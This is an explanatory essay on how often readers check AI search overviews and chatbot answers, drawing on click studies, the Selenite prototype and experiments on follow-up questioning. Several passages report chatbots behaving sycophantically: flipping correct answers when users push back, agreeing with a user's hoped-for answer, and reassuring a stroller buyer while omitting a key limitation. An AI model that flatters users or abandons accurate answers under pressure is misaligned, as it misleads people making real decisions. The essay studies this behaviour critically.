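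People can reasonably check less when a system has actually improved. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), an economic analysis, includes an example with two models that give false answers 20% and 13% of the time. A user with high stakes gains 3 units from a correct answer and loses 10 from a false one, so turning a false answer into a correct one is worth 13 units. Preventing all errors would therefore be worth 2.6 units per question with the first model and about 1.7 with the second. If each check is all-or-nothing and catches the same share of errors with either model, the user should put about a third less effort or money into checking the second. But users can make this adjustment only if they know how often each model errs, and readers of overviews seldom do.

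People who don't know a subject take longer to check a claim and are less likely to find the flaw. A first-time parent, for example, doesn't know which sites to trust. Checking is therefore less worthwhile for the people who most need it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a lack of expertise seemed to explain most cases in which people did not verify. The participant who verified more when unable to judge an answer is an exception, and that approach is probably sensible when a good source is one click away.

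### Predictions for a fixed overview

A fixed overview has text that stays the same whatever the reader does. Five predictions about its readers follow. "Direct evidence" here means that experiments with older aids measured the effect itself. Applying their results to overviews still requires an inference.

1. Readers check less after a run of overviews in which they noticed no errors, and more after they notice one. There is direct evidence for both parts, but it is mixed on whether a longer run makes people more careless and on how reliably a failure restores checking.
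2. Readers check less under time pressure. This is an analogy with direct evidence that people miss more failures when they have more work to do.
3. Readers check less when the subject is unfamiliar. This rests mainly on the checking rule and on what a few users have said about themselves.
4. Readers check doubtful claims more often than they search for missing items. The direct evidence is that people catch false alarms more often than misses. Extending it to sentences and missing criteria is an analogy, which the arithmetic of the two checks supports.
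5. Readers check better systems less. This rests mostly on the checking rule, because the direct evidence on reliability is mixed.

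## How often readers check overviews

A small study of Selenite's users offers a test of these predictions. After the experiment on strollers and robot vacuums, Liu and colleagues watched eight other people, including students, software engineers, a dermatologist and an accountant, use the tool in sessions of up to an hour. Participants read three web pages on each of two unfamiliar topics, then explored a topic of their choice. The researchers had warned them that the tool might overlook things and encouraged them to explore on their own as well.

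Three of the participants were wary of the labels that show which criteria a paragraph discusses. They tested the labels on a handful of paragraphs and were satisfied. After that, participants tended to rely on the labels and read only the paragraphs about criteria they cared about. This fits the prediction that people check less after a period in which they notice no errors, but a handful of paragraphs is a weak test. If one label in ten were wrong, someone who checked five would have a 59% chance of finding no errors.

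Three people also worried that the list of criteria might lack something important. Participants knew they could request more criteria, but nobody did. One said the list already went far beyond what they could have identified alone, and another would not have minded if it missed minor criteria. Both comments are sensible, but someone new to a subject can't tell whether a missing criterion is minor. Requesting more would also have been a poor check, because GPT-4 would have written the new criteria too.

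Selenite could also produce a detailed analysis of a passage, which three people opened a total of eight times. Liu and colleagues suggest that people rarely used it because the web pages were easy to understand, the labels gave enough information, and the wait of five to ten seconds was too long. If the wait put them off, few people will spend five minutes checking a claim about overhead lockers. However, the analysis explained a passage and did not check its accuracy, so its low use is weak evidence about how often readers check.

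When they could choose their own subject, four participants chose one they had researched before and used the overview to check what they knew. All four found something they had missed. One had recently chosen a mattress without considering how much movement on one side disturbs the person on the other. Liu and colleagues don't report whether anyone looked for a criterion that Selenite had missed, although people who already knew the subject were best placed to find one.

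A study of eight people can show that a behavior occurs, but not how common it is. None of the eight requested more criteria, but even if they had been a random sample, which they weren't, that result would be compatible with up to 31% of all users doing so. They also had only 20 minutes for each assigned topic and no purchase to make.

The earlier experiment with 12 people is more encouraging. After reading two assigned articles, participants made an average of 2.0 extra Google searches with Selenite and 0.3 without it, and opened an average of 2.8 extra pages with it and 0.4 without it. An overview can therefore lead people to read more. But Selenite suggested what to search for next, and the researchers invited participants to look further. People see a Google summary before they open any pages, and they may not open any afterwards.

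### Clicks with and without an AI summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

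Some of this difference could come from the searches themselves, since questions are more likely to produce a summary and may need less reading. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) still found the gap after controlling for the length and form of each search and for differences between people, but they note that such data can't establish that the summaries caused it.

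The click rates are probably too low, because the researchers did not see the pages that people saw. They repeated the searches in April and compared the links they found with the next address each person had visited. If a result had dropped off the first page by then, a click on it counted as leaving Google for another site. They also collected only the first three sources cited in each summary.

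### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomized experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. They paid participants to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. For 396 people, the extension left Google unchanged. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode for all their searches. More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

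Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 times for people who did not see it. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) gives these later figures; Radsch was the discussant when the researchers presented their own paper. People clicked on no outside website in 73% of searches with the overview and 54% without it. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, which is strong evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared.

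Citations inside the overviews accounted for about 7% of the outside clicks on those searches, or roughly 2.6 clicks for every 100 overviews. That rate is higher than Pew's 1% but still very low.

At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, so the overviews had not made search seem better or worse. But these ratings measure impressions, and a buyer who believed a false claim about lockers would have no reason to rate the quality lower.

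In the experiment, people who reached a website after seeing an overview stayed about as long as people who had not seen one, and were about as likely to leave immediately. I see no sign in these results that the remaining visitors were reading more carefully, though Google has argued that AI sends websites fewer but better visits.

The experiment measures how often an overview replaces a website visit that people would otherwise have made. The fall in clicks does not measure a fall in checking, because people without an overview open a website to get an answer and have no summary to check. Agarwal and Sen observed automation bias in ordinary life, among people who did not know what the researchers were testing. The experiment did not test whether people got worse answers or made worse decisions.

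### AI Mode and ChatGPT

People click even less when a conversation replaces the page of results. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, describes a field experiment by Stephanie Wang and four colleagues on 1,100 people's everyday use of Google. For a week, according to Dobler (2026) in *Studie*, some of them had only AI Mode. This lowered their click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click on an outside website, by 18.8 percentage points. Removing both AI Mode and AI Overviews raised the rate by 8.8 points.

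The second figure is close to what Agarwal and Sen found. Removing overviews raised the share of searches with an outside click from 40% to 50%, counting searches that never triggered an overview. AI Mode lowered the share to 30%, a smaller fall than in Wang's experiment. But many people in Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group dropped out or installed software to get the ordinary results back, and those who stayed may have liked AI Mode more than most people do. Agarwal and Sen also counted a whole conversation as one search, which gave people several chances to click.

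Participants in Wang's experiment trusted the information less in AI Mode and complained that it offered fewer sources, but they also clicked less. This suggests that distrust does not reliably lead people to check. The share using rival search engines rose by 11.2 percentage points, so some participants may have checked elsewhere, though they may just have wanted their old results page back.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found a larger gap in American desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025. People went on to an outside website from 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google searches. The figures are hard to compare because many people use ChatGPT for tasks with no source to open, such as drafting a letter. ChatGPT also answered some questions without searching the web.

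### What people say and what they do

People's stated attitudes toward AI only loosely predict how often they click. Before their experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how much they trusted information from AI and how comfortable they were using AI tools to find it. Removing the overviews raised clicks by about 0.28 per search among people who were comfortable with the tools and by 0.15 among the rest, so overviews had been replacing more of the comfortable users' reading. The difference between people with high and low trust was smaller and could be due to chance.

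Surveys about checking can give a very different impression from browsing records, even if everyone answers honestly, because surveys usually count people while records count occasions. In Shi and colleagues' data, only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside website, but 25.6% of the households that used ChatGPT visited one from it at least once in ten months. For Google, the figures were 31.1% of searches and 90.4% of households. A survey that asked people whether they ever open a source would get something like the household figures.

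The same arithmetic can make frequent users look more careful than they are. Suppose everyone opens a source for 2% of the overviews they read. Someone who reads ten overviews a day is almost certain to open at least one source in a month, while someone who reads four a month has only an 8% chance of doing so. If asked whether they click on sources, the first person will say yes and the second will probably say no, although they are equally likely to check any given overview.

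Broad answer categories also hide differences between readers. Columbia Journalism Review reports a survey by the consulting firm Bain & Company in which 80% of consumers relied on AI summaries or search previews at least 40% of the time, without clicking through. That 80% would include both someone who clicks through on half of her searches and someone who almost never does.

Readers can also misremember how often they check, just as the pilots wrongly remembered signs of a fire. They may remember one evening spent comparing sources and forget the 50 summaries they accepted at a glance. Some will also claim to check more than they do, since most people know they ought to.

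Browsing records can make people look less careful than they are. A desktop browser extension does not record a parent looking up a stroller on her phone, measuring a box in the hall, or recognizing a false statement because she already knows the facts.

### Watching researchers at work

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, avoided some of these problems by watching people directly. Sixteen academic researchers, from doctoral students to faculty members, spent half an hour on a task from their own work that they had already planned to do with a language model, such as finding literature or summarizing a paper. They thought aloud while they worked, then gave an interview. The team did not tell them beforehand that it was interested in verification.

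Whether participants checked an answer depended on seven factors, which often acted together. Some participants compared the answer with its source, while others judged whether the reference looked credible or whether the answer matched their question. This last check can catch an irrelevant answer, but not a false one that addresses the question.

None of the participants who used Google's Gemini tried its function for double-checking an answer, and nobody used Selenite's offer of more criteria either. An extra feature may therefore do little if the reader has to decide to use it.

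The tools also made checking difficult. ChatGPT sometimes put references in the text, sometimes gave only a list or bare links, and sometimes gave no references. Both ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, listed sources that their answers did not refer to, so readers could not tell what those sources were meant to support. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also found answers that did not faithfully reflect their sources.

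Ordinary readers probably check less than these academic researchers did. Most shoppers, for example, don't have researchers' professional reasons to get facts right or their experience in judging sources, and they don't have someone watching them and asking why they do things.

### Judging a source by its name

A reader can form an opinion of a source without opening it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe earlier research by Soo Young Rieh, in which scholars judging web pages were influenced by the source's reputation, the author's credentials and the type of web address. A citation in an overview gives some of the same clues, so a reader who recognizes the name of a newspaper or consumer magazine may feel no need to open the source.

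A familiar name is some evidence, because a respected magazine is more likely to be right than an unknown shop. But the name doesn't show whether the source supports the overview's claim, which is the most important question. Visani Scozzi and colleagues distinguished between checking that a source is authentic and checking that it has authority. A source can pass both tests without supporting the sentence beside it, and the pages cited in Google's overviews failed to support about one claim in nine. Suppose the sentence about overhead lockers links to a well-known magazine, which may have written only that some compact strollers fit on some airlines. A buyer who sees the name and trusts the magazine then believes something it never printed.

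*The Rise of AI Search*, by Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), reports that references also significantly increased trust in AI search results in general. People may need that reassurance, since participants in the *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) experiment trusted AI search less than traditional search on average. But the browsing data suggest that only one to three readers in 100 open a link, so most readers who find a claim more believable because it has a citation haven't checked the source.

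### Clicks and checks

Readers can click a link without checking the overview, or check it without clicking. The table shows five things the stroller buyer might do after reading a Google overview, and how Pew Research Center would have classified each one.

| What she does next | Category | Could it expose the false claim about lockers? | Could it reveal the missing recline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the airline's page, which the overview cites | Click on a cited source | Yes | No |
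| Buys the compact stroller from a shop in the results | Click on a search result | Probably not | Probably not |
| Types in the manufacturer's address and looks up the folded size | Leaving Google for another site | Yes | Only by luck |
| Closes the browser and phones her sister | End of session | Perhaps | Probably |
| Closes the browser, satisfied | End of session | No | No |

The last two rows look the same in the browsing data, even though phoning her sister is the best way to find the missing criterion and closing the browser checks nothing.

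Many searches also need no check. Someone who wants to know when a match starts can read the answer and leave, which search marketers call "good abandonment". By the checking rule, most people who skip the sources for such a question are right to do so. Low click rates would show that people check too little only if the rates were equally low for claims that could change an important decision, and none of these studies measured clicks for those claims separately.

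These click rates limit how many errors readers can catch through citations. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample had about 13 claims each. At 2.6 citation clicks per 100 overviews, readers would check only about one claim in 500, even if every click were an attempt to verify a claim and tested just one. This figure is rough because the claim and click counts come from different sets of searches. Readers may also choose to check the claims that matter most to them. But if a false claim looks ordinary, hardly anyone will discover it by opening its source.

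Citations help even less with omissions, because a criterion the overview leaves out has no link. The buyer would learn about newborns only if a guide she opened for another reason mentioned them.

People who do leave an AI answer may not be looking for alternatives either. Citation Labs, a marketing agency, compared how people choose products and brands in AI Mode and in ordinary Google search. In AI Mode, 64% of participants clicked nothing, and 74% of their shortlists came straight from the AI's output. Those who visited other websites did so mainly to verify a choice they had already accepted, whereas users of ordinary search clicked to discover and compare options. A buyer who clicks mainly to verify might learn that the compact stroller is too wide for the locker, but she would be much less likely to come across the full-size model with a seat that reclines flat.

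## What changes when readers can question the system

Browsing records show whether readers leave an AI answer, but readers can also stay and type a question about it. The students in Skitka's flight simulator could only follow or ignore the aid's fixed messages. The aid made errors at a set rate, and the gauges beside it were always right.

A chatbot meets none of these four conditions. Its answer changes with the question, its reliability varies with topic and wording, and there is no gauge beside it to check the answer against. The reader can also object, ask for more or supply a fact, rather than only accept or reject the answer. Such exchanges make some errors easier to find, but they also make others more believable.

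### How a question can recover a missing criterion

In an invented dialogue, the stroller buyer reads the eight headings and types, "My baby is due in March. What does this list leave out for a newborn?" The chatbot replies that the seat has to recline flat or take a carrycot. She asks which of the four models are suitable from birth, and it names two. The compact model isn't one of them, and she confirms on the manufacturer's page that it isn't suitable from birth.

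She could ask this without knowing about reclining seats. Her question worked because it told the chatbot the baby's age, which her first request hadn't mentioned, and because it asked what was missing instead of asking for confirmation.

Asking the question also takes her only thirty seconds, which costs about 17 cents at $20 an hour. With the invented figures used earlier, a 5% chance of a missing criterion and a $300 loss, the question is worth asking if it reveals the gap, when there is one, more than about once in 90 tries.

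Current models can often supply what they have left out when asked. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models descriptions of companies where AI use correlated with better results, without enough evidence that one caused the other. The models pointed out this lack of evidence in 92% to 100% of their answers when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when prompted for practical advice. A single request to reconsider the judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored the warning in 71% to 100% of cases.

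The models had therefore left out a warning that they could easily produce. But Okumura's follow-up named the missing subject, and a reader who thinks to ask about causes has already identified most of what is missing. The buyer's question was less specific, since it mentioned newborns but not seats. "What did you leave out?" is even less specific, and Okumura did not test any question like it.

### How often people question an answer

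In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies to chatbots. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of these replies, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. After accepting one answer, people asked for evidence or confirmation in 8.2% of their next replies and disputed the next answer in 10.1%.

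These rates are much higher than the share of readers who open a cited source, but the comparison is biased in favor of conversation. The data include only people who wrote back, not those who read an overview and left. Some of the disputes probably required no vigilance. Conversations with many questions and objections were more common in technical help than in writing tasks, and users can easily see that something is wrong when a program won't run. On the other hand, the records don't show whether people checked an answer elsewhere.

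The classification also has no category for questions about what is missing, such as the buyer's question about newborns. It counts requests for evidence, reasons or confirmation, all of which concern something the chatbot has already stated. The classifier would probably have counted the buyer's question as acceptance because it doesn't dispute anything the chatbot said.

The closest evidence on omissions is still the study of eight Selenite users, none of whom requested more criteria. Readers who believe an answer includes all the key information have no reason to ask what is missing. One participant in the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) gave this belief as a reason for not verifying an answer: "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

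### Whether questioning catches errors

No experiment described here measured whether readers ask about missing criteria and obtain them by asking. Two measured whether questioning the system helps people reject wrong answers, and the results were disappointing.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 freely, and the instructions suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as asking for its reasoning or presenting each answer separately in a fresh conversation. Participants knew that GPT-3.5 was usually right. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

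Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

Each participant had one question that the model had previously answered wrongly, 192 in all. Participants got 72 of these right (38%), which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, participants drew out contradictions or useful facts. Questioning therefore helped participants get past about one in five of the wrong answers, even though they had instructions and spent around seven minutes on each question.

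Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less toward its preferred answer than the other half and did better when it was wrong, so asking for the case against a stroller may be worthwhile. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the difference in overall accuracy (73% against 69%) could be due to chance. The study also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but questioning it may be less likely to expose the ones that remain.

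In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT. Participants agreed with nine of ChatGPT's 13 wrong first answers. They then tried the same questions again with a list of sample follow-ups, such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a mistake in the other three.

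The follow-ups made people request sources more often. ChatGPT provided them in 17 of 48 cases in the first round and 30 of 47 in the second. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly in 11 cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked its sources in seven of them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that questions help most when they lead readers to evidence outside the conversation.

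### When the claim and the check come from the same system

When a reader asks a chatbot whether it is sure, the reply comes from the same model that made the claim. A gap in the model's training that caused an error in the claim can easily cause another in the check, so the two errors tend to occur together.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested ways to get small open models to correct their wrong answers to short factual questions. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, had given 81 answers that were still wrong after one request to answer again. Further requests corrected two of them, and a fresh conversation corrected none. When allowed to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these errors but also on 62% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so abstaining was only weak evidence of a mistake. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, but a reader who already knows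 the right answer doesn't need to question the system.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the claim about overhead lockers is wrong, and that asking again exposes an error as rarely as it did in Tran's test. If the chatbot repeats the claim, the chance of an error falls only to 19.6%. If the reader instead checks the manufacturer's and airline's pages and finds no error, it falls to about 6%, using the detection rate assumed earlier. Larger models may correct themselves more often than Tran's did, but a repeated answer is still much weaker evidence than it seems.

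Outside evidence can help a model correct errors it would otherwise repeat. When Tran gave models one retrieved sentence that contained the answer, they corrected 67% to 76% of their persistent errors, compared with at most 12% when the sentence lacked it. Asking the system to "find this stroller's folded size and my airline's limits" is therefore better than asking "Are you sure it fits?" The request can bring in pages that the first answer didn't use, and the buyer can open them herself.

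A reader who questions the system should check that it gives her an actual page, not just a mention of one. In the data that Biswas and Lin analyzed, 31.9% of the answers invoked research, experts or other authorities, while 1.3% contained a web address. The true gap is smaller, because about a third of the apparent references to authority were false matches in a small audit, and the saved records may lack links that users saw.

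Some people check one chatbot with another, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) counts as verification. Asking a second model is a more independent check than asking the first model another question, but models from different companies also share weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items on all three attempts. Chance would produce some overlap on a hard test, and written overviews involve different skills. But Selenite's stroller list and the one compiled from web reviews also shared a gap.

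A weak check does the most harm when it replaces a better one. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance of a missing criterion, that a follow-up question to the chatbot would reveal it 30% of the time, and that the buyer's sister would spot it 60% of the time. If the buyer only phones her sister, a missing criterion goes unnoticed in 2% of cases. If she asks the chatbot and then feels no need to phone, that rises to 3.5%. If she does both, and her sister still spots 60% of what the chatbot missed, it falls to 1.4%. The follow-up question takes little effort and is worth asking, but an answer that everything is fine should hardly change what she does next.

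### When a doubtful question brings reassurance

In a second constructed dialogue, the buyer already likes the compact model. She types, "The compact one should be fine for my baby, right?" The chatbot calls it an excellent choice and mentions its five-point harness, padded seat and safety certificate. She asks, "Are you sure?" and it replies that it is, adding that many parents use this stroller every day. She now feels that she has checked twice. Everything the chatbot has told her about the stroller is true, but it has not mentioned that the seat is suitable only from six months.

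Her question included the answer she hoped for but not the baby's age. The missing age alone could explain the bad reply, but sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, makes such a reply more likely. Sycophancy can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which asking "are you sure?" flipped an average of 46% of answers across ten models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same question changed only 4% to 11% of answers from newer models. The tasks differed, so the two results don't show how much models have improved. The newer models also reversed 13% to 27.5% of their initially correct judgments when users asserted something false.

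Models differ in how much they change their answers under pushback, which an average doesn't show. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven recent models. They compared each exchange, which had a question, an answer and one line of pushback, with the same exchange without the pushback. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5 mini's verdicts shifted by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but by five when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts shifted less when the user stated a view (13 points) than when the user disputed the answer (22 points), and Claude Opus 5's did not shift.

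A stated opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers varied between tries than on questions where it always gave the same verdict. This is unfortunate for readers, because uncertain answers are the most worth questioning.

A model that changes its answer may be sycophantic, or it may have found a mistake. Huang and Zhang used arithmetic problems to tell the two apart. When faced with an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote out the calculation again, and it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Most of the models ran without visible reasoning, so they might resist pressure better in products that let them reason first.

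If a buyer objects to the claim about lockers and gets a different answer, she therefore can't tell whether the new one is better. She has learned only that the model's answer can change when she objects, which is a good reason to open the airline's page.

The wording of her question matters even when she is careful. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites evidence that models respond quite differently when the same view is phrased as a question rather than an assertion. "Which of these are unsuitable for a newborn, and why?" is safer than "It's fine, right?" because it doesn't signal which answer she wants.

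### How explanations raise confidence

People usually ask follow-up questions to get an explanation. A good explanation should help them judge the answer, but models can explain wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants' confidence rose in 19 of the 47 repeated tasks and fell in eight, although they changed only three answers. Some said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, but according to Tran's results, repetition is poor evidence that an answer is right.

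Kim's group followed this with a larger experiment that varied whether answers came with explanations and sources. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that explanations could make people rely on an answer more, while sources helped them reject wrong answers. Both could also make people less willing to ask a follow-up question, so a thorough first answer may discourage the questions that would reveal its gaps. However, participants couldn't see replies to their follow-up questions, so they had less reason to ask them than people using a real chatbot.

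In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who could research GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

A conversation can also raise confidence for good reason. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, ran two experiments with 54 people each. Participants chose between two options by uncovering facts one at a time and taking notes. An assistant summarized the notes on request, then asked what mattered most to them or what they still needed to know. People with the assistant chose more accurately and felt more confident than people without it. The assistant made no recommendations and was supposed to restate only what participants had written, so it gave them few new claims to accept uncritically. Readers of an overview get the facts from the system too, instead of gathering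 them themselves, so their confidence is harder to justify.

### Answers that vary from one try to the next

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the models answered them repeatedly. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

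These figures probably exaggerate how much written overviews vary, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. But an overview also makes many claims, any of which could be wrong. If each of its 13 claims had a 97% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, only about two thirds of overviews would be free of errors.

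Models with similar scores can also differ in consistency. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on 25 solvable problems. The uncertainty ranges of their first scores overlapped, but Astra solved all 25 problems in each of three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them consistently across the three.

Readers might stay alert if the system's reliability varied. Varying reliability kept people alert when they monitored a simulated aircraft, but they could see the failures. Readers can also see some failures in a conversation, such as when the model contradicts itself. One of Kim's participants asked ChatGPT whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Many of the successful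 participants in Recchia's experiment also caught the model contradicting itself.

But a reader who asks once sees one answer and can't tell from it that asking again would have produced a different one. Accuracy can also vary by topic. If a chatbot has been right about recipes and train times for months, she may trust it just as much about strollers, where it could be less accurate.

I think readers will notice many contradictions about simple facts when both versions appear in the same conversation. They are much less likely to notice that a criterion appears in some answers and not in others. If a model lists a flat recline in 70% of its overviews, three buyers in ten will get a list that omits it but looks complete. A buyer who requested the list in three separate conversations would have less than a 3% chance of never seeing the recline, if the omissions were independent. Asking again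 won't help if the model always leaves it out.

### A month of conversations

Even if one conversation helps, regular use might make people worse at judging information for themselves. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) studied this at MIT with 67 people over four weeks (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*). In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

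The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. Participants changed their minds in 81% of conversations about items they had first judged wrongly, and kept their view in 99% of conversations about items they had judged correctly. But their accuracy on new items, without the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from failing to recognize fake news.

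Both scores come from judgments that people made immediately after talking to the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started. The judgments people made at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, are a better measure of lasting skill. Those fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance. The researchers acknowledge that tiredness or short-term dependence within a session could explain much of the larger fall. They also describe no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI, so they can't rule out that people would have got worse anyway.

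The study is stronger evidence that people failed to learn from the chatbot than that the chatbot damaged their judgment. According to MIT News, about a quarter of participants felt they were improving while their performance declined. Getting good answers feels much like learning to judge them, so a stroller buyer could make the same mistake after months of asking a chatbot good questions.

The experiment can't show whether people became less likely to catch the chatbot's errors. The researchers had already removed the six items that the chatbot misjudged, so participants had little reason to doubt it. The researchers would have had to keep some of those items to measure how checking changes over repeated conversations.

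## What changes when the overview adapts to the reader

The stroller buyer found her missing criterion by telling the chatbot that her baby was due in March. If the chatbot had stored that fact from an earlier conversation, it could have put a flat recline in its first list. But a system that tailors an overview to a reader can also omit something she needs because it is wrong about her. Selenite, the 2023 prototype, adapted to its readers with a simple method that Liu and colleagues published.

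### How Selenite chooses what to suggest

While the buyer reads an article, Selenite times how long she spends on each paragraph and counts two seconds or more as reading it. It has already labeled the paragraphs with the criteria they discuss, so at the end of the page it can sort the criteria into three groups:

- **Seen:** she spent at least two seconds on a paragraph about the criterion.
- **Skipped:** the article discusses the criterion, but she passed over those paragraphs.
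- **Not yet met:** the criterion is on Selenite's list, but none of the articles she has opened discusses it.

Two seconds is a low threshold for counting a paragraph as read, since someone reading 240 words a minute gets through only about eight words. A reader who leaves the page open to answer the door counts as having read the paragraph on brakes, while an experienced parent may skip it because she already knows how they work. Liu and colleagues set the threshold by trial and suggest that later versions could allow for a paragraph's length or detect when the reader is idle.

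Selenite then suggests two criteria from the "not yet met" group as topics for further searches. It looks for the pair with the highest value of

β × (relevance) + (diversity).

Relevance is how closely the two suggested criteria relate to the ones she has seen. To estimate it, Selenite puts a candidate and a criterion she has seen into a sentence saying that people tend to consider them together or trade one off against the other. GPT-2, an early language model, scores how predictable that sentence is. Diversity is how much the two suggestions differ in meaning. Another model represents each criterion as a list of numbers, and Selenite measures how far apart the lists are. β is a positive number, chosen by the designers, that sets the weight of relevance against diversity.

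Suppose the buyer has read about price and folding, and three criteria remain: brakes (relevance score 0.8), ease of assembly (0.7) and compatibility with a car seat (0.5). These scores and the diversity scores below are invented.

| Pair | Relevance | Diversity | Total if β = 1 | Total if β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes and assembly | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | **4.8** |
| Brakes and car seat | 1.3 | 0.6 | **1.9** | 4.5 |
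| Assembly and car seat | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.1 |

Selenite suggests brakes and car seats if β is 1, but brakes and assembly if β is above 1.5. This could matter a good deal to the buyer, because a page about attaching an infant car seat is likely to mention newborns and a page about assembly is not. She never sees β and has no reason to wonder about it.

With a longer list, Selenite repeatedly drops the criterion that adds least to the total until two remain. This is faster than comparing every pair but can miss the best one.

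### Suggestions that widen the search

The suggestions are the best argument for adaptation, because they direct readers to things they have not considered. In the experiment with 12 people, participants searched more with Selenite (2.01 extra searches on average, compared with 0.33) and wrote down more additional criteria (1.58, compared with 0.33).

These averages imply about 0.8 new criteria per search with Selenite and one without it, so the gain seems to have come from more searches rather than better ones. Because the experiment compared the whole tool with no tool, it can't show how much of the gain came from the suggestions. In the later sessions with eight people, however, one participant reading about e-readers said they would have missed file formats and syncing between devices if the tool hadn't suggested looking into them.

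Every suggestion came from Selenite's own list of criteria, so the suggestions could point readers to criteria they had not yet read about, but not to any missing from the list. If the list had no entry for newborns, no value of β would bring them up. A search for "best baby strollers" by car seat compatibility might still turn up the flat recline by luck, but only because it leads to pages that Selenite did not write.

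The assistant that Quan and Chin tested adapted differently. It summarized the reader's own notes, then asked what she still needed to know. Participants explored more when the summaries kept the details. When the summaries gave only the main point, participants showed signs of less unnecessary searching, though this pattern was only descriptive. So even the form of a summary may affect when people decide they have read enough.

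### Products that remember their users

Selenite responded only to what someone read about one topic, but newer products draw on far more. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, describe how ChatGPT and Claude let people enter their occupation, interests and values. The products also store memories about them and use all this information to tailor answers.

In June 2026 OpenAI added a personal finance feature to ChatGPT that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes how OpenAI illustrated the feature at launch with two answers to the same request about saving money. Both recommended spending less and automating savings, but one used the person's location and salary to present the advice. Rahman and colleagues also cite a NerdWallet survey in which one in five Americans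 who had followed financial advice from AI had acted immediately, without asking a follow-up question.

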